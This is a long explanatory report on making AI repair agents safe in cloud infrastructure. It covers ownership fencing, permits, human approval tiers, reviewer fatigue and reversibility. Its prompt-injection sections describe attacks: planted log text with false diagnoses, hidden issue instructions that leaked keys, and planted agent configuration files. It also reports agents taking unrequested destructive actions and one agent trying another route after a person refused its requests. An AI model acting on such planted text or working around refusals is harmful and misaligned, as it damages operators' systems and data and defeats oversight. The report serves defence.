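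Kubernetes uses leases for leader election, which chooses one copy of a controller to act while the others stand by. The leader regularly renews a shared Lease record. By default in Kubernetes' own components, a leader stops acting after failing to renew for 10 seconds, and another copy can take over after 15 seconds without a renewal. Each copy times the renewals on its own clock, so the clocks don't have to show the same time as long as they run at about the same speed.

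A version check on the Lease record prevents two copies from claiming it at once, but two copies can still act at once. The Kubernetes library that runs these elections does not guarantee otherwise, according to its own comments. A frozen leader can't detect that its lease has expired, and when it resumes it may send a write it had already prepared. Kubernetes' API server does not check that write against the Lease. The Lease also counts leadership changes, and that count could serve as an ownership number if targets checked it.

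This is usually tolerable for a controller that keeps comparing the live system with a declaration, because it can correct a bad update on its next pass, but it can't restore the data on a deleted volume.

### Ownership numbers for agents

Jarmak applies Chubby's principle to groups of coding agents. The system raises a number called the ownership epoch each time it reassigns a job, and every write to a shared target must carry the current epoch. The check has to happen where the change takes effect, such as the branch of a repository, rather than earlier in the scheduler, which may be wrong about which workers are still active.

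A command with a current number can still be wrong. If agent B decided to delete the volume, its command would still need a valid approval and have to meet any condition on the volume's state. Jarmak also gives each attempt at a job its own identity, so that a late result from an old attempt can't overwrite the result of a successful retry.

The record of who owns each job must survive the failure of any worker, but Jarmak argues that a single durable database is enough for a modest number of agents. These recommendations come mainly from older research on distributed systems and have had little testing with agents. To test such a system, Jarmak suggests giving the scheduler outdated information and delivering results after it has reassigned the job. The research tool Sieve found bugs in mature Kubernetes controllers in a similar way.

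*Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) tested related checks on an emulated mobile network. AI planners propose changes, such as putting a radio cell to sleep to save energy. A separate program approves each change, and an adapter makes it only if the affected settings still have the version number that the approval relied on. The adapter compares the numbers and makes the change in one step. It refused the change in all 13 valid trials with an outdated number and made the change in all 13 trials with a current number.

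A second experiment showed that a version check can miss a lease. Liu and colleagues ran 72 pairs of four-minute tests in which several sources sent requests and some held exclusive leases. The version check was on throughout, but taking a lease did not change the version number. In 66 of the 72 tests without further protection, at least one source changed settings while another held an exclusive lease on them. The researchers then added a guard at the adapter that checked for leases, and it refused all 259 observed attempts to make such changes.

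The guard also refused 368 requests from sources that held the lease, because it checked whether a lease existed but not who held it. The completion rate for requests not designed as conflicts fell by about 8 percentage points, although some of those requests would have violated a lease. An ownership number would let the adapter distinguish the current holder from other sources. All the requests came from scripts, so the experiments test the adapter's checks but do not show how often AI planners would conflict.

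An agent should respond differently to these two kinds of refusal. If its information is out of date but it still has the job, it can read the current state and try again. In a third experiment by Liu and colleagues, a scripted controller that did this at once delivered 89.9% of data transfers on time, compared with 77.3% when it waited for its next scheduled decision. An agent refused because its ownership number is old should stop, because another agent now has the job. If it could get a new number and resend its old command, the fence would not stop it.

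The tool that carries out a command can also change while the command waits. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) describes this problem in GitHub's MCP server, a program that lets agents work with GitHub. Version 1.4 creates private repositories by default, whereas version 1.3 creates public ones. If an agent prepares a command for version 1.4 without specifying visibility, and the company returns to version 1.3 while the command awaits approval, it will create a public repository.

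Kim and Kang's system records which version of the tool the agent was using and whether a particular replacement would have the same effect. A lease keeps the selected version available for the command, and a final fence checks the program and its configuration just before they take effect. In a test with six waiting commands, the system completed the three that would still create a private repository and blocked the three that would create a public one. Requiring the original version blocked all six, while approving the new release for every command let all six through.

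### Permits that pass between services

Santos-Grueiro's commit-time authorization relies on a single-use reservation when one service holds the approval and another holds the resource. Just before the write, the approval service issues a reservation for one exact change to one version of the resource. As part of the write, the service that holds the resource checks the reservation and marks it as used, which prevents reuse.

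Such a permit can still work after the approval is withdrawn, but only for a limited time. If a permit lasts τ and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the permit can work for at most τ + 2ε after issue. The clock error counts twice because the approval service's clock may run ahead while the other service's clock runs behind. With a lifetime of 60 seconds and an error of up to one second, the deletion could still go through 62 seconds after the permit is issued, even if an engineer withdraws approval right after issue. Santos-Grueiro proved this limit in Lean. For withdrawal to take effect immediately, the approval service would have to be able to cancel the permit, or both services would have to coordinate the write.

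A permit can also outlast an agent's turn, because the approval service checks whether the agent still has the job only when it issues the permit. If agent A obtains a permit and then freezes, it might use that permit after agent B takes over. The coordinator could prevent this by waiting long enough for all of A's permits to expire before giving B the job, much as Chubby waits before reassigning a lock whose holder has failed.

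Very short permit lifetimes reduce the risk but can block legitimate work. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, sixteen workers shared one program, and the typical delay between getting a permit and using it was 342 milliseconds. Almost no changes went through when permits lasted 100 milliseconds. When each worker had its own program, the delay fell to about 21 milliseconds, and more than 95% of changes to separate resources succeeded with the same permit lifetime. An agent should therefore get its permit after it finishes reasoning, since a single model call can take longer than any of these delays.

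Longer permit lifetimes did not help workers competing for one resource. Even when permits lasted ten seconds, only one of every sixteen changes succeeded, because the first change raised the version number and made the other fifteen permits useless.

### What a fence leaves open

A fence works only if the target can store and compare ownership numbers. A company can add that check to its own database, but it can't add it to a cloud provider's delete operation. Jarmak allows for a gateway in front of the target that makes the check instead. This works only if no write can bypass the gateway.

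A gateway also leaves a gap. It might accept and forward A's command with number 33, but the network could delay the command until after B has taken over with number 34. To close this gap, the gateway would have to wait for the outcome of A's command before letting B start, which could take a long time if the provider never replied.

A fence also does not show whether an earlier command took effect. If A's delete command had reached the provider before A's machine froze, V-17 would already be gone when B took over. B could discover this by looking for the volume, but many actions leave no obvious trace. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, stress that the end of a lease does not undo a command already sent, and that a new ownership number is not evidence that the old command failed.

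In one example, two agents share a budget of two payments, one each. Agent B makes its payment. Agent A sends its own, but the reply is lost, so the system assumes A has failed and returns A's share to the budget. B spends that share too, and then A's original payment goes through, making three payments from a budget of two. A fence that began rejecting A's number after the timeout would not help if the payment service had already accepted the request.

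Zhu and Wang propose keeping A's share reserved until the payment service confirms what happened. If it never does, the system writes off the share instead of letting anyone spend it again. This keeps spending within the limit but can leave part of the budget unused if the payment had failed. The same rule could apply to an agent that may delete at most five volumes, with every unanswered delete command counting as one of the five.

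## Can outsiders steer the agent through the text it reads?

A repair agent reads logs, error messages, bug reports and proposed code changes, and outsiders can write parts of all of these. If their text leads the agent to a wrong diagnosis, the agent may use its own valid credentials to make a harmful repair. In a 2025 study, planted log entries led agents to propose the attacker's chosen repair in 90% of trials. Newer models resist many, but not all, such attempts.

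Security engineers call this prompt injection. Someone who controls part of a language model's input uses it to make the model do something its operator did not intend. The attacker can do this without talking to the model, by leaving text where the model will later read it. The attack works because a model receives both its instructions and the material it examines as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart.

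### From a failed request to a harmful repair

An outsider can put text into a company's logs without breaking in. When a request fails, applications commonly record what the user sent to help engineers find the fault. Cloud providers also record file names, request parameters and the text a browser sends to identify itself. The sender chooses all of these, so *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) recommends treating logs as untrusted input whenever a language model reads them.

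An attack through the logs generally goes like this:

1. An outsider sends a public website requests that fail. They contain text with a false explanation of the errors and a matching remedy.
2. The application logs the failures, including that text.
3. The errors set off an alarm, which starts the agent. An agent that runs on a schedule needs no alarm.
4. The agent searches the logs for a cause and adopts the false explanation as its diagnosis.
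5. The agent applies the remedy or recommends it to a person, and the system becomes easier to attack.

The agent is looking for a cause and a fix, and the planted text supplies a ready-made version of both without ever telling the agent to abandon its job.

### The study of manipulated telemetry

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, automated this attack and tested it on agents from AIOpsLab. (AIOps means using AI in IT operations.) They used three demonstration applications, two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs: installing software from the attacker's source, returning to a version with a known security flaw, and weakening a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times. The attacking program had no inside knowledge and used only the applications' public interfaces.

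The attack's average success rate was 90%, or 89% if calculated from the paper's count of 20 failed runs. It succeeded less often against GPT-4.1 (84%) than against GPT-4o (96%). The lowest success rate was 82%, on a hotel booking application where outsiders could influence only the web addresses in its records, and the encoding of those addresses garbled the text.

Cruder injections, such as telling the agent to ignore its instructions, failed every time. In about half of those runs, the agent recognised an attack. Microsoft's and Meta's programs for detecting injected text missed all of the planted diagnoses, and a third detector, DataSentinel, missed 85%.

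The 90% figure may overstate the danger during a real outage. The applications had no real fault, so there was no true explanation for the agent to find instead of the false one. A trial also counted as a success if the agent only recommended the repair, and both models tested are now old.

In *LogJack*, independent researcher Shah (2026) tested eight models, some of them newer, in April 2026. Shah planted 32 texts in cloud logs, error reports and build output, tested each text five times on each model, and intercepted the models' commands before they took effect. The table shows five of the models. The last column comes from 50 runs on harmless logs.

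| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Sonnet never ran the planted command, but the text probably still influenced it, because it ran other dangerous commands only when the logs contained an attack. Opus's results don't show this influence, because it ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on logs containing an attack. Llama's 44% suggests that it treats log text as an instruction, whether or not an attacker wrote it.

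Telling the models to investigate but not fix anything cut the share of planted commands they ran to below 2% for every model except Llama, which still ran 30%. That instruction also rules out automatic repair. Of the cloud providers' own filters, Microsoft's caught one of the 32 texts and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same texts outside a log. Shah identified dangerous commands by matching patterns, a crude method, and did not test any agent in production.

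### Issues that misled agents in pipelines

Anyone with a GitHub account can usually file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public project. Google used a Gemini model to sort issues for Gemini CLI, its command-line agent, and the pipeline copied each issue's title and text into the model's prompt. The agent had access to a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud access token and a GitHub token that could change issues and pull requests. In *PromptPwnd*, Daelman describes a test on a private copy with test credentials, in which hidden instructions in an issue led the agent to publish the keys in that issue. The post does not report any theft of real credentials, and Google fixed the flaw within four days of the report. Daelman's employer, Aikido Security, sells tools that find such flaws.

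A second case ended in an unauthorised release. In December 2025, the maintainers of Cline, an AI coding tool with about 5 million installs, added a Claude agent to sort issues. Any GitHub user could trigger it, and it could run any command. The security researcher adnanthekhan reports in *Clinejection* that, on a copy of the repository, an issue title alone made the agent run a planted command in every attempt.

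The agent's GitHub token had restricted permissions, but the agent's run could still write to a cache of files that the nightly release pipeline later used. An attacker could use that pipeline to reach the credentials for publishing Cline.

adnanthekhan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and got no answer until publishing it on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent, stopped using the cache in its release pipelines and replaced its credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line tool. On 17 February, somebody used the token that was still active to publish a version that also installed OpenClaw on users' machines. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, OpenClaw is a legitimate program, no malicious code reached users, and the release was available for about eight hours.

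The intruder may have got the token by misleading the agent. adnanthekhan presumes so and found signs that someone had tampered with the cache in the preceding weeks, but could not establish how they got in.

### Instructions that arrive with the code

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on agents that review pull requests and sort issues, using live GitHub pipelines in temporary repositories. Excluding attacks that only run up costs, the three Claude models, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all ignored instructions in the text of an issue or pull request.

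Configuration files were more dangerous. Many projects keep standing instructions for agents in a file such as CLAUDE.md. A stranger can add or change that file in a pull request, and the software around the model then loads the stranger's version as if the project's owner had written it. Seven of the nine models followed the planted instructions in both attacks, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted.

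In one of these attacks, a pull request contained a subtle security flaw and a configuration file saying that a separate team reviewed that kind of code. Claude reported the flaw only when the file was absent. The attack involved no stolen credential and no command.

Simulated tests miss many of these attacks. Fourteen attack routes worked in live pipelines, but the benchmark AgentDojo classed 10 of them as safe, and InjecAgent classed all 14 as safe. This happened mainly because the benchmarks' simulated tools hold none of the credentials that a real run leaves on the machine.

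### Withholding secrets and write access

The most direct defence is to give a run that reads outsiders' text no secrets and no power to change anything. GitHub Agentic Workflows does this by default. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the agent works in an isolated container with read-only access, while a separate program holds the key for the language model. The agent can only queue proposed changes. After it stops, fixed programs discard any type of change the workflow's author did not allow, enforce limits such as three pull requests per run, and remove secrets. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes a further scan for injection attempts and malicious patches before any change takes effect.

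GitHub gives no test results for this design, and researchers have found a case where it did not prevent an attack. *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (InfoQ, July 2026) reports that the security company Noma used a public issue to make such an agent post data from private code repositories in a public comment. The attack needed no permissions beyond those the workflow's owner had already given the agent, which could read the organisation's private repositories and post comments. An agent that reads strangers' text and can publish a reply should therefore have access only to data the company is willing to make public.

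Khelifi and colleagues found that only 9.4% of the GitHub Agentic Workflows files they labelled explicitly addressed prompt injection, so the rest depend on the built-in protections.

Isbarov and colleagues measured what several defences cost. They tried nine attacks that arrive by pull request and five ordinary reviews.

| Defence | Attacks that still worked | Ordinary reviews completed |
|---|---|---|
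| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Do not leave the GitHub token on the machine | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove instruction files from the code | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| All three of the above | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| All three, and ignore outside contributors | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |

Restricting the agent's tools did not stop any of the four attacks on its judgement, because it can overlook a flaw without using a tool. Limiting the agent to giving advice did not stop them either, because its advice was still wrong. Ignoring outsiders stopped every attack in this set, but an open-source project that does so loses automatic reviews for the contributors it knows least about.

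### Replacing strangers' text with labels

Another defence is to give the agent structured fields with outsiders' text removed. Pasquini and colleagues built AIOpsShield to do this. Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield sends a unique marker through every public entry point it can find, then searches the telemetry for the marker to identify the fields outsiders can fill. It then writes a template for each type of record. When the agent later reads a log, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of those fields with labels such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused 500 errors. Engineers can still read the original log.

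With AIOpsShield in place, none of the repeated attacks worked. The agent also handled ordinary faults almost as well, succeeding in 17 of 36 runs, compared with 18 without the protection.

AIOpsShield finds exposed fields with the same crawling and request-sending program that the attack uses, so the security test could not show whether a different attacker would find a field that AIOpsShield had missed. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that AIOpsShield may also fail on records with no regular structure and that it does not protect against a malicious tool. Some faults occur only when a user enters a particular value, and an agent that sees only a label in place of that value would struggle to diagnose them. The method also suits logs much better than issues and pull requests, where the agent has to read the stranger's text.

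### Letting a separate program apply the change

A company can also have the agent propose changes in a fixed format, which an ordinary program with no language model then checks and applies. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) argues that an attacker who has misled the model gains nothing if that program refuses the action. One system in the survey checks every action against a policy before it runs. With a strict policy, the attackers' success rate fell from 74.6% to 0%, assuming that the checking program was not compromised.

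The separate program must treat the agent's output as data. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), which covers 1,033 AI-assisted pipeline components, describes a pattern in which an attacker's influence passes through the agent's output into a later script. If the script runs that output as a command, it carries out the attack with the permissions that the company withheld from the agent. Fixed playbooks like those Microsoft's network agents use avoid this problem, but a false diagnosis can still lead an agent to choose the wrong one.

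### A planted diagnosis that passes every check

Suppose the company's test jobs process files from customers, and a stranger uploads files that make the jobs fail. The error log contains text in which the stranger blames leftover temporary volumes and recommends clearing them. The agent lists the volumes, finds V-17 unused and proposes to delete it, although it holds the only copy of last month's test results. The stranger did not need to know that V-17 existed.

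The agent's credential covers V-17. The engineer has approved this exact deletion and has not withdrawn the approval. The volume is still at version 12, nothing is using it, and the agent has the newest ownership number. Every check passes, so the provider deletes the volume.

None of those checks tests whether leftover volumes caused the failures. The company could test for this by allowing the deletion only if the provider reports that the account has reached its storage limit. The stranger can't write that report, so this condition would block the deletion.

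But somebody has to think of such a condition in advance, and many diagnoses can't be checked against a simple fact. In one of Pasquini and colleagues' attacks, the false diagnosis was that outdated web server software caused the errors, which no single reading from the system could confirm or rule out. The agent looked up the server's exact version and added it to the report. The researchers expect such accurate details to make a false diagnosis more convincing to the person who approves the repair, but they did not test this on human reviewers.

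## Which repairs should wait for a person, and how well do people review them?

Repairs that could destroy data or disrupt many users should wait for a person. An agent can reasonably make smaller changes alone if the company has tested how to undo them. But human approval alone is a weak safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which paid testers approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands that appeared among their ordinary requests.

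### The cost of waiting

While a repair waits for approval, the fault continues and the target has more time to change, as V-17 did between 10:00 and 10:20. An agent that acts without approval avoids this delay, but if it makes a mistake, it may cause a worse outage than the one it was repairing.

As a rough rule, waiting is worthwhile when

p × q × D > c × T.

Here p is the chance that the proposed repair is harmful, q is the chance that a reviewer catches a harmful one, D is the damage it would do, c is the cost of the outage per minute and T is the wait in minutes. Suppose the outage costs $100 a minute and approval takes 20 minutes, so waiting costs $2,000. If 5% of repairs would each do $100,000 of damage and reviewers catch half of those, review saves $2,500 per repair on average. If reviewers catch only one in seven, it saves about $700, and the company would do better to let the agent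 act. (The rule ignores good repairs that reviewers refuse, which would make waiting more expensive.)

### Sorting repairs into tiers

Companies can't estimate these numbers during every incident, so they can sort repairs in advance. Podala Narasimha proposes these tiers for Kubernetes.

| What the agent does | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe: read logs and settings | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
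| Propose: open a pull request or prepare a trial plan | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person merges the pull request |
| Act: change something directly | Automatic | Notify staff | Needs approval |
| Destroy: delete something | Needs approval | Needs approval | Forbidden |

When a change needs approval, the gateway holds it and shows an engineer the exact command, a preview of the effects, the agent's reasons and who requested it. However, the paper's sample gateway policy does not match the table. The policy allows an agent to restart a service in production with approval but blocks the same restart in development, where the table lists it as automatic.

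Tiers like these depend on labels, which may not reflect what is at stake. V-17 belongs to the company's test jobs, so an engineer could approve its deletion even though it holds the only copy of last month's results. The PocketOS agent assumed that the deletion it ran would affect only staging.

Sorting repairs by reversibility addresses part of this problem. In *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026) compare restarting a database with clearing a cache (a store of temporary copies). Each might have a 70% chance of fixing a fault. But on scales from 0 to 1, they rate the restart at 0.70 for blast radius and 0.25 for reversibility, and clearing the cache at 0.10 and 0.98. An agent could clear the cache on its own, but it should wait for a person before restarting the database.

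Dai and colleagues estimate reversibility from records of whether past rollbacks succeeded within a time limit. This standard is sensible because an untested rollback may fail when someone needs it. However, a change that is easy to undo can still do lasting harm before someone reverses it. For example, an engineer can close a firewall port in seconds but can't take back data that an intruder copied while it was open.

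Commercial products put the approval step in different places. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage et al., 2026) compares eight products using the vendors' documentation. Databricks' agent tries a fix on cloned data and applies it once a user approves. Acceldata's agents run approved playbooks, and Monte Carlo leaves most repairs to people.

The evidence for using agents gets weaker as they are given more authority. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) surveyed 185 publications and standards on agents that operate networks and cloud systems. They found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less for agents that change configurations or run the whole repair loop. They define each level of autonomy by the agent's read tools, its write tools and the checks it cannot bypass, so a company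 that grants a new write tool should also add a check.

### Deciding whether to act at all

Most repair software looks for the best available repair and makes it. Dai and colleagues treat whether to act as a separate problem. Their system can carry out one of 12 repairs, hand the incident to a person, wait for more evidence or do nothing.

The operator sets a budget for false repairs, meaning repairs that fail or make the incident worse. The system learns from past incidents to solve

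max E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ ε.

The reward r is 1 for resolving the incident, 0 for partly resolving it or handing it over, and negative for a failure. The cost c is 1 for a false repair and 0 otherwise, ε is the budget, and γ gives later steps less weight. The budget limits the average, so the system also checks each repair individually:

1. It estimates three risks for each candidate: how many services the repair could affect, how likely a rollback is to fail, and how uncertain the outcome is. It measures uncertainty by how much five separately trained predictors disagree.
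2. It rejects a candidate that exceeds the limit on any one of these risks.
3. It ranks the remaining candidates, partly by how well they worked in similar past incidents.
4. It makes the top-ranked repair only if that seems more useful than handing the incident to a person.

The last step is the escalation rule, which favours a person when the diagnosis is uncertain or the service is important, and the agent when the diagnosis is clear and the on-call engineers are busy.

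In one example, a network fault cut off a payment service. The repair listed in the runbook (a fixed table of repairs) was a restart, which could have corrupted payments in progress. The system rejected the restart because it scored 0.59 for irreversibility, above the limit of 0.55. Instead, the system closed the service's existing connections in an orderly way, and the incident ended in 52 seconds.

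Dai and colleagues tested the system on Train Ticket, a demonstration booking application made up of 41 services. They injected 1,664 faults of 11 types and kept 15% of the data for the final test.

| Method | Incidents resolved | False repairs | Handed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without risk checks | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| The system without its risk limits | 73.1% | 20.1% | 3.8% |
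| The system with a fixed escalation threshold | 77.9% | 12.4% | 43.8% |
| The full system | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

The full system made 39% fewer false repairs than the runbook and escalated 17% fewer decisions to a person than the version with a fixed threshold. In their conclusion, Dai and colleagues call the avoided escalations "unnecessary", but the 17% figure covers all escalations, and they did not measure which ones a person needed to see.

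Much of the reduction in false repairs may have come from people taking over decisions from the system. Dai and colleagues do not specify whether the false repair rate is a share of all decisions or only of those in which the system acted. If it is a share of all decisions, at least 17.6% of the repairs made by the full system were false, hardly better than the runbook's 18.3%. The system also exceeded its false repair budget of 10%, with a rate of 11.2%. With a budget of 5% the rate was 7.8%, and with a budget of 20% it was 16.2%.

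The escalation rule escalates least often when staff are busiest. At an on-call load of 0.8, the system handed only 2.8% of decisions to people, compared with 7.2% for the fixed threshold. Dai and colleagues say this saves people's attention for ambiguous cases, but a major outage is likely to keep everyone busy, so the agent would act alone most often when a mistake could add to a crisis. They give no false repair rate for those conditions.

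It is unclear how well the results would carry over to a real company. They come from one application, with one faulty service at a time and a fixed list of repairs that excludes choices such as which earlier version to restore. The system learned from a simulated operator who chose at random a quarter of the time. Misdiagnosis was also less of a problem than it would be for current agents. The agents in SREGym misdiagnosed between 27% and 62% of faults, and in this study, replacing 30% of the diagnoses with random ones raised false repairs to 15.1%.

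### How closely people read requests

The most direct evidence on reviewers comes from Anthropic's study of Claude Code. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to run commands. Most of these commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate does not necessarily mean that users are careless. Anthropic therefore also tested whether people notice a dangerous command.

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

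Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate model checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%), and the testers caught only six that it missed. A reviewer who saw fewer requests might do better, but the study did not test this.

Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default in August 2026, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. The comparison also does not show how often auto mode blocks safe commands.

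A second Anthropic analysis covered real sessions that the company's safety system had flagged. The agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they were doing.

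Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people get so many permission requests that they stop paying close attention. In a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions, users avoid the requests by starting with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions without review, and in 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do (some reports involved both). A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

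Reviewers of agents' code also seem to look less closely over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while line-by-line comments fell by 22%. The average reviewer's approval rate rose less, from 30.5% in the first half of their reviews to 36.6% in the second.

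Better code could explain part of this, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of its quality. They consider fading attention more likely because the reviewers who became more approving also cut their comments the most. But an experienced reviewer might need fewer comments to reach a sound decision. The typical time before a review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests spent longer in a queue. A wait that long may be acceptable for a new feature, but not for a repair during an outage.

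None of these studies tested whether engineers catch faulty infrastructure changes, such as a Terraform plan that would destroy a database, and no such test appears to have been published. On-call engineers might catch more faults than paid testers because they know their systems and have more at stake, but they might catch fewer when they have to read a long plan in the middle of the night under pressure from customers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that it is largely unknown whether developers who review an agent's code carefully are as careful about the actions it asks to take.

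### The dispute over mandatory sign-off

Supporters of mandatory sign-off can argue that people know things no agent does. For example, a reviewer may remember a colleague mentioning over lunch a plan to use V-17. Sign-off also makes someone responsible for the change. Amazon chose mandatory sign-off as a safeguard after the Cost Explorer incident.

Opponents of mandatory approval argue that people cannot keep up. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports that companies will soon run thousands of agents and that requiring a person's approval is not always advisable. If reviewers approve almost everything, the approval step delays repairs and records consent without much scrutiny. Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, quotes one who refused several requests, then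 watched the agent try another approach and was unsure whether it still respected the intended limit.

Opponents of human review have the better case when actions are frequent and low-risk, but not when they are rare and destructive. If a harmful repair in the earlier example would do $1 million of damage, reviewers who caught only 13.6% of harmful repairs would still save an average of $6,800 per repair reviewed, well above the cost of waiting. Anthropic likewise recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, despite the results for auto mode.

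People should also review requests better when they receive fewer of them. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections will be about preferences rather than safety, but the higher rate suggests that people engage with a proposal when it describes a whole piece of work. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that requests show whether an action can be undone. For V-17, the engineer would learn more from "Delete permanently; no backup exists" than from the command itself.

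An automatic check can screen requests before a person sees them. Inside Anthropic, auto mode stopped Claude from killing processes across about 2,000 Kubernetes pods (groups of running programs) and from granting full administrative control when someone had asked for read-only access to billing. Anthropic selected these examples and gives no success rate for infrastructure commands.

### What official guidance asks for

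The most detailed government advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which Australia's cyber security agency wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies want a person to approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse. Their examples include resetting systems and deleting critical records, which an agent might attempt during a repair. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. They advise companies to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, much as Dai and colleagues do.

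The same document advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading would rule out most repairs to production systems, even with human approval. The advice is voluntary, and vendors already sell agents for tasks well beyond this limit.

The agencies also want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when a person must approve. A fixed table like Podala Narasimha's clearly meets this condition. A learned escalation rule is harder to classify, because the operator sets the budget but software decides which cases go to a person.

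Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published further advice in August 2026, which formal guidance will later replace. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the advice calls for human oversight of higher-risk activity, named people responsible for how each agent operates, and the ability to halt an agent immediately. DIGIT reports that the NCSC wants organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs, since some agents can make decisions in production with little or no human involvement.

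Recent work by the US standards agency NIST mostly concerns other questions. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) covers how to identify agents and manage their authorisation. A set of security controls that NIST released for discussion in January 2026 covers predictive AI rather than agents. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA set out ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* for developers who train or test highly capable agents, and said the practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents. The practices cover incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits, as the PocketOS agent arguably did. The agencies advise shutting down the unwanted activity and strengthening containment before the agent resumes work.

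## Can a bad repair be tested first or undone afterwards?

Testing can catch some bad repairs before they reach customers, and software can undo many others within seconds. Neither can restore data if the agent has destroyed the only copy, so a company also needs copies that the agent cannot delete.

### Three degrees of reversibility

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, divides actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. Engineers can fully undo a reversible change. A compensatable change needs a further action to offset it, usually with some downside.

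| Change | Kind | Way back | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new configuration value | Reversible | Restore the old value | Any requests that failed in the meantime |
| A service cut from ten copies to two | Compensatable | Start eight new copies | Customers turned away, and the loss of whatever the old copies held in memory |
| A deleted volume with no other copy | Irreversible | None | The loss of the data |
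| A leaked password | Irreversible | Replace the password | Whatever an intruder has already taken |
| A published software package | Irreversible | Withdraw it | The copies users have installed |

A restart can be hard to undo because it can interrupt payments in progress and wipe data held only in memory. It can still look like the safest repair available, since it changes no settings that would need to be put back. In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) rate the reversibility of a restart at 0.10 and that of a configuration rollback at 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 1, based on 30 recovery records that they labelled by hand.

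Tallam recommends sorting actions this way when a company writes its policy, and requiring explicit authorisation for any action that nothing can compensate.

### Trying a repair before releasing it

The simplest test is a dry run, which checks a command without carrying it out. It can catch a misspelt field but can't show whether the repair will work. For example, a dry run of the command to delete V-17 would report no problem.

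A sandbox goes further by applying the repair to a copy of the system. Cai and colleagues built one called GuardedAct, which works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the diagnosis and ranks possible repairs of five types: restarting a service, draining it, shifting its traffic, limiting its request rate or restoring an earlier configuration.
2. GuardedAct builds a simplified copy of the system from stand-in programs that replay the last five minutes of measurements. It applies each repair to the copy and simulates the next 60 seconds.
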